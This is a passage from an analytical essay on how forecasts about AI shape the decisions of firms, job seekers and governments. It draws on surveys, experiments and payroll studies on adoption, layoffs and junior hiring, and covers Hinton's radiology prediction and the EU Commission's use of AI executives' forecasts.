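A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, changed what German employers believed about automation and then asked about their plans. Between November 2024 and April 2025 they invited every tax adviser on Germany's official register to take part. They analysed 1,736 responses, and the median firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million.

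Respondents first estimated how many of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. Brüll and colleagues then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups saw an animated chart comparing their estimates with those of the Institute for Employment Research, part of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. One of these groups saw the institute's figures for tax clerks and certified tax assistants, another saw those for tax advisers and auditors, and the third saw figures for all four occupations. The control group saw only its own estimates. All respondents could then revise their estimates.

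| Occupation | Institute's estimate of tasks a computer could do | Respondents who began below it | Average rise in estimates among those shown all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The institute lists an occupation's core tasks and calculates the share that existing technology could do without a person. Tax clerks score 100 percent because even before modern generative AI, software could support bookkeeping, payroll and their other standard tasks. The score is not a forecast that clerks will lose their jobs.

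Brüll and colleagues estimate that a change in beliefs of this size raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from 71 percent. The share planning further training for staff rose by about 5 points, from 76 percent. Respondents also expected revenue to grow by an extra 1.6 points and profit by an extra 2.6, but wages by only 0.3.

The respondents' plans to hire and dismiss people did not detectably change. Brüll and colleagues also matched the respondents to job advertisements posted between April and August 2025, and again found no significant effect. This check is imprecise because only 1.3 percent of firms in the comparison group advertised a job. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50. A fall of more than about 15 percent in the number of firms advertising is therefore unlikely, but a rise of more than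 a third is still possible.

Tax firms had good reasons to keep their clerks. In 2023, Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. Some respondents also said that tax advice is a "people's business". Some clients still bring in a box of receipts at the end of the year, and many want a person to explain the result.

This is strong evidence that a company's beliefs about AI affect its plans to adopt it, but weaker evidence about what the company then does. Someone who has just learned that they underestimated automation may feel they ought to sound keener on it. The experiment did measure one small action. Respondents who had never heard of AI tools for tax work could ask for a link to a page about them. The new information raised the share who did so by only 2.4 percentage points, but 81 percent did so without the information, which left little room for an increase.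 Brüll and colleagues also cite research by Menkhoff, who found that firms generally carry out their stated plans to adopt AI.

The experiment shows much less about fear of rivals. The figures came from a public research institute with no AI to sell, and they described existing technology. A tax adviser might give less weight to a developer's forecast about 2028. Respondents also seem to have taken the information more as good news than as a threat, since the share who saw automation as an opportunity rose by 5.4 points, from 72 percent.

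Competition is also unusually mild in this profession. The German government fixes the price of many tax services, and professional rules limit advertising, so a firm with better AI can't easily undercut its competitors. Each respondent also saw the figures privately, with no reason to think that competitors had seen them. In the two-firm game, seeing the figures would raise a firm's own estimate of *p* without changing what it expects its rival to do. To test whether fear of falling behind drives adoption, researchers could tell a random half of firms how many of their competitors already use AI.

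Two years after the release of ChatGPT, nearly all of the employers' first estimates of what computers could do were below the official estimate. If developers' predictions had strongly influenced these employers, many would likely have overestimated instead.

### What companies have gained so far

Whether the fear is reasonable depends partly on how much companies gain by using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the US, British and German surveys, so the results are less suspect than an AI vendor's would be.

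They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not changed their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the past three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or 2.25 percent in the US. According to TechRadar's *Is AI at work actually helping?*, 60 percent of the executives expected no further effect. If the other 40 percent account for the whole expected gain, they expect an average of about 3.5 percent. Missing that gain would hurt a wholesaler with thin margins but probably wouldn't destroy the business.

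Expereo's survey appears to contradict this, since 90 percent of its respondents said AI had improved productivity. Both results could be true. In the Asia Pacific edition, at least, the figure refers to the parts of the business that AI affected most, and a customer-service team can answer questions faster without the company selling more per employee. Expereo surveyed technology leaders, who may have chosen the tools themselves, while most respondents to the central banks' surveys were chief executives or finance chiefs.

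Executives may also count very light use as using AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed personally used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Expereo classes 62 percent of organisations as still in "limited-use stages" and only 5 percent as having reached transformative adoption.

AI has improved a great deal since January 2026, so these results may understate what it can now do for a company. But a survey of 400 chief executives of large companies, published in October 2026 by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, also found few large effects. Marketplace's *CEOs keep spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that nearly four in five said AI would remain a top investment priority for the next three years, but only 9 percent said current models had transformed their organisation.

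How far behind managers think their company is also depends on which estimate of AI adoption they have seen. Yotzov and colleagues point out that estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. The US Census Bureau found that 18 percent of American businesses used AI in December 2025, while the consultancy McKinsey put the share of organisations at 88 percent that year.

Much of the difference comes from whom the surveys cover and what they count as use. McKinsey counted any organisation that used AI in at least one part of its business. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so giving them more weight raises the reported rate. In February 2024, the Census Bureau's survey found that 5 percent of businesses used AI, but those businesses employed 9 percent of workers. Knowing what other plumbing wholesalers do is more useful to the plumbing wholesaler than either national figure.

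### Do early adopters do better?

Vendors often point to the success of companies that have gone furthest with AI. Cisco calls the most AI-ready 13 percent of organisations "Pacesetters" and attributes their speed and scale to early investment in infrastructure, security and staff. In Expereo's survey, 62 percent of organisations already investing in AI expected strong growth, compared with 31 percent overall.

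These comparisons can't show that adopting AI early improves a company's performance. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Such firms would probably outperform the others even if AI didn't help them. Companies that expect to grow also have more money for experiments, so growth may lead to AI adoption as well as result from it.

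The evidence is better for particular tasks. Brüll and colleagues cite a study in which generative AI made customer-service agents 14 percent more productive, with the largest gains among the least experienced. But this gives a company an advantage only until its competitors adopt the same tool. Once every wholesaler has it, customers may get most of the benefit through better service or lower prices.

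Share price gains after ChatGPT's release reflected the kind of work firms did more than how early they adopted AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite research by Eisfeldt and others, who found that firms whose workers' tasks were highly exposed to AI gained about 5 percent in value, relative to other firms, in the two weeks after the release. Almost none of them could have reorganised their work in that time, so investors were pricing in what they expected AI to do for these firms.

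To measure the advantage of adopting AI early, researchers would need to follow similar firms that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For example, an AI software supplier with too few engineers to serve all its customers at once might choose at random which ones get the product a year before the others.

### How quickly a latecomer can catch up

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives companies a reason to worry less about falling behind. Its authors consider AI transformative, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast its capabilities improve. Many AI chief executives, they say, believe instead that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a related position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First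 Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

If they are right, a competitor that buys the best available AI will not be far ahead within days, because it still has to clean up its data, rewrite its procedures and persuade its staff to work differently. Tim Walsh, who leads KPMG in the US, gave Marketplace much the same explanation for slow returns. He said many companies have decades-old processes and have to put their data in order before they can build AI into them. If so, the wholesaler would have time to see whether a competitor's assistant works before buying one.

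But slow organisational change is also a reason to start early. If reorganising takes three years, a company that starts two years late may stay behind for two years, however good the AI it eventually buys. The table uses the two-firm game with late entry again, keeping the later price at $30 million and changing only the business lost, which was $45 million before. The threshold is the later price divided by the sum of the later price and the business lost.

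| Business lost before catching up | Probability above which to follow a rival that invests |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.75 |
| $45 million | 0.4 |
| $90 million | 0.25 |

Slow change therefore has two opposite effects on this loss. The rival takes customers more slowly but has longer to take them. Which effect is larger depends on what a latecomer can buy and what it has to build itself.

In IBM's survey, 61 percent of chief executives said competitive advantage depended on who had the most advanced generative AI. This seems doubtful for companies that rent their models from the same few developers, since their competitors can easily rent the same ones. Customers also switch from older models to newer ones within months, so a company that waits will probably get a better model.

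Skills and data are harder to buy. A company that has used AI for two years has records of which answers customers rejected and which mistakes cost money. Its staff know when to trust the system and when to check it. A latecomer can hire consultants or people from an early adopter, but neither will know much about the wholesaler's own customers and stock. This is the best argument for starting early, and many executives seem to accept part of it. In IBM's survey, 72 percent said their own data was key to getting value from generative AI.

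The argument has limits. The wholesaler already owns years of sales records and can organize them without buying AI. Some skills may also go out of date quickly. An employee who spent 2024 learning to phrase questions for a chatbot may find that skill less useful when supervising agents that work alone for hours. Knowing which mistakes matter to customers should stay useful longer.

Even where the argument holds, it supports spending on people's skills more than the spending on infrastructure that fear seems to encourage. Anna Tavis, who studies workforce management at New York University, says in *Most CEOs fear underinvesting in AI. Here's what they're missing* (Dunham, 2026) that helping people change their skills is a "much bigger and more important investment" than new tools. But in Cisco's 2026 survey, chief executives put infrastructure ahead of training. Tavis blames the US stock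 market for rewarding investment in infrastructure but not in people.

By contrast, Tavis also described a consultancy whose chief learning officer was told, within two weeks of ChatGPT's public release, to retrain most of its consultants. The consultancy moved very early, but it was investing in its own staff, who could apply some of what they learned to later models. A company that hurries to buy several incompatible tools may have to resolve those incompatibilities before it can use anything better. The half of IBM's respondents with disconnected technology may now face this problem.

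The wholesaler can get much of the benefit of starting early by tidying its product data, letting two or three teams use AI for real work, and recording how long orders take before and after. If a competitor's assistant then starts to win customers, the wholesaler will have less to learn before it can respond.

Companies whose main product is something AI can already make have less time to adopt it. A translation agency or a small software firm could lose customers to the AI itself, even if none of its rivals adopts it. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives in information and communications, and in administrative support, expected larger productivity gains from AI than executives in most other industries. A year's delay could cost a company in those industries far more than it would cost a plumbing supplier.

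## Cutting jobs and choosing careers on the strength of a forecast

A company that expects AI to do some of its work soon may stop hiring for that work before it has AI that can do it. Suppose a junior employee leaves the plumbing wholesaler's customer-service team. Recruiting and training a replacement would cost $30,000, and the new employee would then bring in $1,500 a month more than their wages. The manager has heard Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and wonders whether to leave the job empty for a year.

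Hiring now earns the wholesaler an extra $18,000 over that year. But if AI takes over the work at the end of it, the $30,000 spent on training is wasted. A manager who thinks the chance of that is above 60 percent (18 divided by 30) therefore does better to wait, and the job goes unfilled that year even if the AI turns out not to work.

The wholesaler should, however, keep employees who already know the job until the AI works, because it has paid for their training and would lose $1,500 for each month they were gone. A forecast alone is therefore likely to stop hiring long before it causes layoffs, and people looking for their first job are likely to suffer most. A company that dismisses trained staff before the AI works probably has another reason too, such as needing the money or wanting to impress investors.

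### What employers say they are doing

Three surveys published in early 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), published by Harvard Business Review, reports a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 finance executives for Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of US companies with revenue above $500 million, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026).

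| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Davenport and Srinivasan | Large job cuts because of AI already in use | 2% |
| | Job cuts in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| | Reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI | nearly 90% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Work that AI has replaced or will replace | 44% |
| | No roles that AI will replace | 50% |
| KPMG, in Axios | A smaller workforce in 2026 because of AI | 9% |
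| | More hiring in 2026 because of AI | 55% |

Davenport and Srinivasan conclude that job cuts in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" the number from actual use, as quoted in Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*. That ratio is probably too high. The 2 percent figure for actual use covers only large cuts, while the 60 percent figure for anticipation seems to include small ones, and their report refers to "actual or planned" reductions. Davenport and Srinivasan also run an advisory firm that helps companies measure the value of AI, and its partner sells training, according to the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). The firm and its partner would both benefit if executives concluded that they had acted without enough measurement or training.

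Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI would change each firm's total employment. After weighting the answers to represent the US economy, they estimated that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95 percent confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000). Firms with at least 500 employees expected an average cut of 0.7 percent, while smaller firms expected a slight increase. The executives answered between November 2025 and mid-January 2026 (Atlanta Fed, 2026), before most of that year's advances in AI.

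Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Davenport and Srinivasan counted employers that cut jobs, however few, but the 0.4 percent is a share of jobs. If 60 percent of employers each cut two thirds of one percent of their staff, total employment would fall by 0.4 percent. KPMG asked about the overall direction of hiring, so a chief executive who planned to replace ten clerks with twelve engineers would count as hiring more. The period also matters. In a larger KPMG survey the previous summer, 35 percent of chief executives worldwide planned reductions in some areas over the next two to five years.

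Even so, the 60 percent is hard to reconcile with a survey that compared expectations with later results. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had. Many executives had apparently overestimated either what AI would do or how quickly they would act on it. Yet the share expecting a reduction over the following year rose to 39 percent.

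### When AI gets the blame

An employer may also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". According to Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some companies were doing this, although AI was also displacing some workers.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas keeps the best-known count of American job cuts by stated reason. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. But the count records what employers announced and does not independently measure the cause, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

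*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) found that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 percent over the same period, to 692,510. More than half of this fall was in government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025. Without government, the total still fell by almost a quarter. These totals are consistent with employers citing AI as a more fashionable explanation in place of older ones, but also with AI starting to remove jobs while other causes of job loss weakened.

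Employers have a motive to blame AI for job cuts. According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that doing so "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past overhiring. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, summarises a Resume.org poll of 1,000 hiring managers in which 59 percent admitted emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The poll does not show that 59 percent of such explanations are false, since managers can emphasise AI's role without inventing it.

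Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, shows how hard it can be to separate the motives for job cuts. In February 2026 it cut more than 4,000 jobs, about 40 percent of its staff, and Dorsey attributed the cuts to AI. According to Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Dorsey presented them as a bet on where the technology was heading, but also said that some of the jobs came from overhiring during the pandemic. Both reasons could be real, and a company with too many employees may use a forecast about AI as an occasion to cut jobs.

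Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the advisory firm Gartner, which found that more than half of businesses with revenue of at least $250 million plan to fund AI by cutting costs and employing fewer sales and administrative staff. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. A prediction about AI can help cause these cuts even if AI never does the work of the people who leave, because the company only has to believe that the money for their salaries would be better spent on data centres or software.

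The household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The plan depends partly on automation that the company has yet to install, but the four-year schedule allows it to slow the cuts if the technology works less well than expected.

### The missing young workers

Payroll records don't depend on what employers choose to say. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

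The 19 percent is a relative figure. If employment of young people had grown by 10 percent in the less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would mean that it had fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed ones (0.81 × 1.10 = 0.89). Many of the missing workers may also never have been hired, rather than having lost a job.

Something other than AI could have caused the gap. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and many exposed jobs are easy to do from home. In an earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tried to rule out some of these explanations. They found a relative decline of 16 percent after allowing for firm-wide shocks, and the result held when they excluded technology companies. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than those where it mainly helps people do it.

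Other researchers dispute the result. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026), Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened once they also accounted for working from home. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates.

Evidence from other countries is mixed too. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. This roughly fits employers keeping their staff but recruiting more slowly. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also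 fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy was at least part of the cause.

None of these studies can show whether employers are hiring fewer juniors because AI already does the work or because they expect it to. Employers acting only on that expectation would still keep experienced staff, because they have already trained them. The drop in hiring is concentrated in jobs that AI automates, but this fits both explanations, since those are the jobs where a manager would expect AI to take over.

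Researchers could distinguish replacement from anticipation by matching payroll records with records of each firm's AI use. If junior hiring fell only after a firm started using AI for junior tasks, replacement would be the better explanation. If it fell just as much in firms that had bought no AI, anticipation or some other cause would be more likely. Asking managers at those firms, before hiring fell, what they expected of AI would help distinguish anticipation from other causes.

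### What German managers would give to a junior

Rost and Stephany studied something closer to the manager's decision. Between June and August 2026, they ran an experiment within a regular business survey sent to chief executives of German firms. They received 1,435 responses from manufacturing and from information-based industries such as software and consulting. Two thirds of the respondents used AI at least several times a week.

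Each respondent imagined that the firm needed more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees typically do. A random half read about standardised work, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer enquiries. The other half read about work that required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as preparing individual recommendations. Respondents then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

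The average for standardised work was about 3.2, and complexity lowered the score by 0.54 points. Respondents also wanted people to check the AI's results, rating the importance of such checks at an average of 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work.

So these managers considered what the junior would do rather than simply assuming that AI would replace juniors, which suggests some judgement about what AI is good at. But the vacancy was imaginary, and the experiment varied the task without varying any forecast about AI, so it cannot show whether a developer's prediction would have changed their minds. The experiment with German tax advisers did change beliefs about automation, but had no detectable effect on plans to hire or dismiss people.

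Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked the managers how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Managers expected to hire fewer juniors and fewer experienced people, with the larger reduction for juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more of the experienced people, to supervise the AI. Of the information-industry firms with at least 100 employees, 43 percent expected to hire fewer juniors.

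The answers are also relevant to AI washing. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was likely to fall again, 41.9 percent expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms with neither sustained decline nor sustained growth. Firm size and industry did not explain the difference. The managers were answering a research institute's questionnaire that seemed confidential, so they had little reason to try to impress investors. Some may sincerely attribute cuts to AI that poor sales would have forced anyway, while others may be turning to AI because they need to save money. Rost and Stephany had not planned this comparison in advance, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

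### Early cuts and second thoughts

Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion and found little link between cutting jobs and getting good returns. Angelo reports that about 80 percent of the companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, and that the rate was nearly the same among companies with high returns as among those with small returns or worse results. This suggests that employers who cut jobs could not reliably judge in advance what AI would soon do. The companies that gained most used AI to make their employees more productive.

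This comparison suggests that returns on AI do not come from cutting jobs, but it does not prove that the cuts were a mistake. A company might have had even worse returns without them, or might see the benefit later.

A study by Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues offers a possible reason. They examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Ma (2026) explains in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* that employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative when their company announced AI-related layoffs. Firms whose employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Managers' optimism about AI, as expressed in about 10,000 earnings calls, was not significantly related to productivity.

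Ma concludes that the layoffs defeat their own purpose, because frightened employees resist the tools meant to make them more efficient. The fall in sentiment around the announcements is good evidence that the layoffs upset employees. It is less certain that this reaction lowers productivity, since employees may like AI more when their company is already doing well, and people who have just seen colleagues dismissed may post angrier reviews without working any differently.

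Ma and colleagues also found that share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs, although Block's jumped. So if executives blame AI for layoffs to please investors, it usually doesn't raise the share price much.

Some employers have reversed their cuts. Human Resources Director describes research by Careerminds, a company that sells services to employers making layoffs. In that research, 35.6 percent of employers said they had rehired for more than half of the roles they had cut. Some leaders said their AI tools had needed more human help than they expected.

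Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case. Its workforce shrank by 40 percent between late 2022 and 2024, through a hiring freeze and by not replacing people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, credited AI. The website Intelligibberish (2026) recounts that the company invested in human customer-service staff again in 2025 because quality had suffered. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost. Klarna kept its AI assistant, so its mistake was to overestimate how much of the work AI could do well. Because it had shrunk mainly by attrition, it could correct the mistake by recruiting. Companies that lay off experienced people may find it harder to get them back.

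### The radiologists

Students have to act on forecasts even earlier than employers do. In the United States, radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, spend four years at medical school and at least five more in training. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, who then worked part-time for Google, thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

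The forecast was plausible because radiologists look for patterns in digital images, hospitals had large archives of labelled scans, and neural networks had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs. The advice also depended on hospitals letting AI work without a radiologist and on doctors not ordering many more scans.

Many students took the threat seriously. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong et al., 2019) surveyed 322 students from Canada's 17 medical schools. Only 29 percent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 percent thought it would reduce demand for them. Among students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, anxiety about AI led about one in six not to consider it. Students with more experience of radiology, or more confidence in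 their understanding of AI, were less anxious.

*Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit et al., 2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 medical schools, and 49 percent said AI had made them less likely to consider radiology. Most of those students might never have chosen it, so the Canadian figure is a better guide to how many future radiologists the fear could have deterred. Both surveys recorded students' intentions but didn't track what they later chose. They also can't show how much of the anxiety came from Hinton, whose remark was one of many similar predictions.

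Hospitals still wanted radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that by 2025, American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology places and average pay was $520,000, about 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than when Hinton gave his advice, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

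AI had meanwhile become useful in radiology. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, as Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent. This is a large saving, but it comes from one type of scan, read mainly to look for cancer. Radiologists also compare many kinds of images, advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures. When scans become quicker and cheaper to read, doctors may also order more of them.

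Hinton's ten years ended in November 2026. If American hospitals had taken his advice and admitted no new trainees from 2017, they would have had no newly trained radiologists from about 2022, in the middle of a shortage. Training new ones would then have taken at least another five years. The mistake would have harmed patients and hospitals more than it harmed most students who turned down radiology, because those students could still have become another kind of doctor.

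The case is less reassuring for someone choosing a career now. An American who starts medical school in 2026 and specialises in radiology will finish training in about 2035, and today's AI is already far more capable than anything Hinton had seen in 2016. That student needs to know whether hospitals, insurers and courts will still require a doctor to take responsibility for scan results, more than whether AI will read scans well.

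## How predictions reach government budgets and rules

Governments often have to plan further ahead than AI forecasts reach. The European Union sets its budget for seven years at a time, based on a proposal from the European Commission, its executive. In May 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a conference how she wanted to change the next budget, which will run from 2028 to 2034. She said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year".

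The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025) that the Commission eventually supplied statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia. Few documents connect a politician's words to developers' predictions so directly. All three men lead companies likely to sell more if governments expect powerful AI soon.

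In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). Their open letter called the three men's claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatures (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

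The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested. "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios," a spokesperson said, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This reply was milder than the speech, but some accounts had exaggerated what the speech said. For example, MLex summarised von der Leyen as claiming that AI would reach human reasoning, when she had said that AI would "approach" it.

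The 2050 date she used for comparison is close to 2047, the median forecast in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If the Commission took its older date from researchers and its newer one from chief executives, some of the 24-year change comes from the change in sources rather than progress in AI.

By December 2026 the forecast looked much better than the scientists had expected. They had stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. In 2026 AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The forecast's phrase "approach human reasoning" is too vague to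 score exactly, but it fits what happened in mathematics. The scientists were still right to ask for independent advice, because the Commission had relied on three people with commercial interests in AI and could not have known that they would be roughly right.

### Did the forecast change the budget?

Nothing in the disclosure shows that the forecast changed any spending. The full text of von der Leyen's *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) mainly argues for budget flexibility. About 90 percent of the current budget was committed from the start, and the flexible part was worth less than 4 percent. She cited AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, to show why that was too little. She added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so she was using the forecast partly to show how quickly forecasts go out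 of date.

Her case would have been almost as strong without the sentence about AI, because the EU had just had to pay for its responses to a pandemic, an energy crisis and the war in Ukraine under a budget designed in 2019 and 2020. She also proposed a single fund for strategic industries, including AI, space, biotechnology and defence, but justified it on the more ordinary ground that companies found the existing programmes too complicated. Some IT start-ups had not applied because the application would have cost 20 percent of the grant.

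Two months later the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, von der Leyen called it more flexible and promised that member states' contributions would stay constant. The plan also included €49 billion for the student exchange programme Erasmus (Euronews, 2025) and support for farmers, poorer regions and Ukraine. To show that the chief executives' predictions had affected the budget, a researcher would need evidence such as an internal draft from before officials collected the predictions and a later draft with more money for AI.

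### Other ways in

Official consultations leave a better record than speeches do. Anthropic's March 2025 submission, for example, answered the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several other replies. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that in the global competition over AI, "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

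Trump had ordered the plan in January, before the companies replied, and had already said its goal was to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. Google's submission quoted this goal and welcomed it. Companies that want something from officials have good reason to adopt their language, so a match between a submission and a policy does not show who persuaded whom to think of AI as a race.

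The companies had also been making the argument for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, opposed safety regulation, arguing that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese dominance. Developers also publish their own geopolitical forecasts, such as Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (May 2026). The blog post *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026) discusses that forecast alongside a manifesto by Palantir, which sells software to armed forces.

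Some people bring their expectations about AI into government. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the British government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Governments need people who understand the industry, and many such people have worked or invested in it. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), ICCL urged the European Commission to check candidates for its new panel of AI scientists for such ties. It argued that AI companies had invested heavily in universities and could influence regulators indirectly through academics.

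Private meetings are harder to study. Amodei and the heads of other AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026, and outsiders have little way of knowing which predictions they made. Officials may also use the developers' products to look for evidence. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL says that a Commission reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT. The Commission said that humans always oversee its use of AI.

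Governments also watch each other. On 21 January 2025, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. She complained that she too often heard Europe was "late to the race", according to Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. A plan of that size probably took longer than three weeks to prepare, but Stargate may have affected how large a figure she wanted to announce.

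This kind of rivalry is older than the current predictions about AGI. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared the national AI strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany published in the late 2010s. They found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, recalled their country's great achievements, pointed to foreign competitors and concluded that national leaders had to act.

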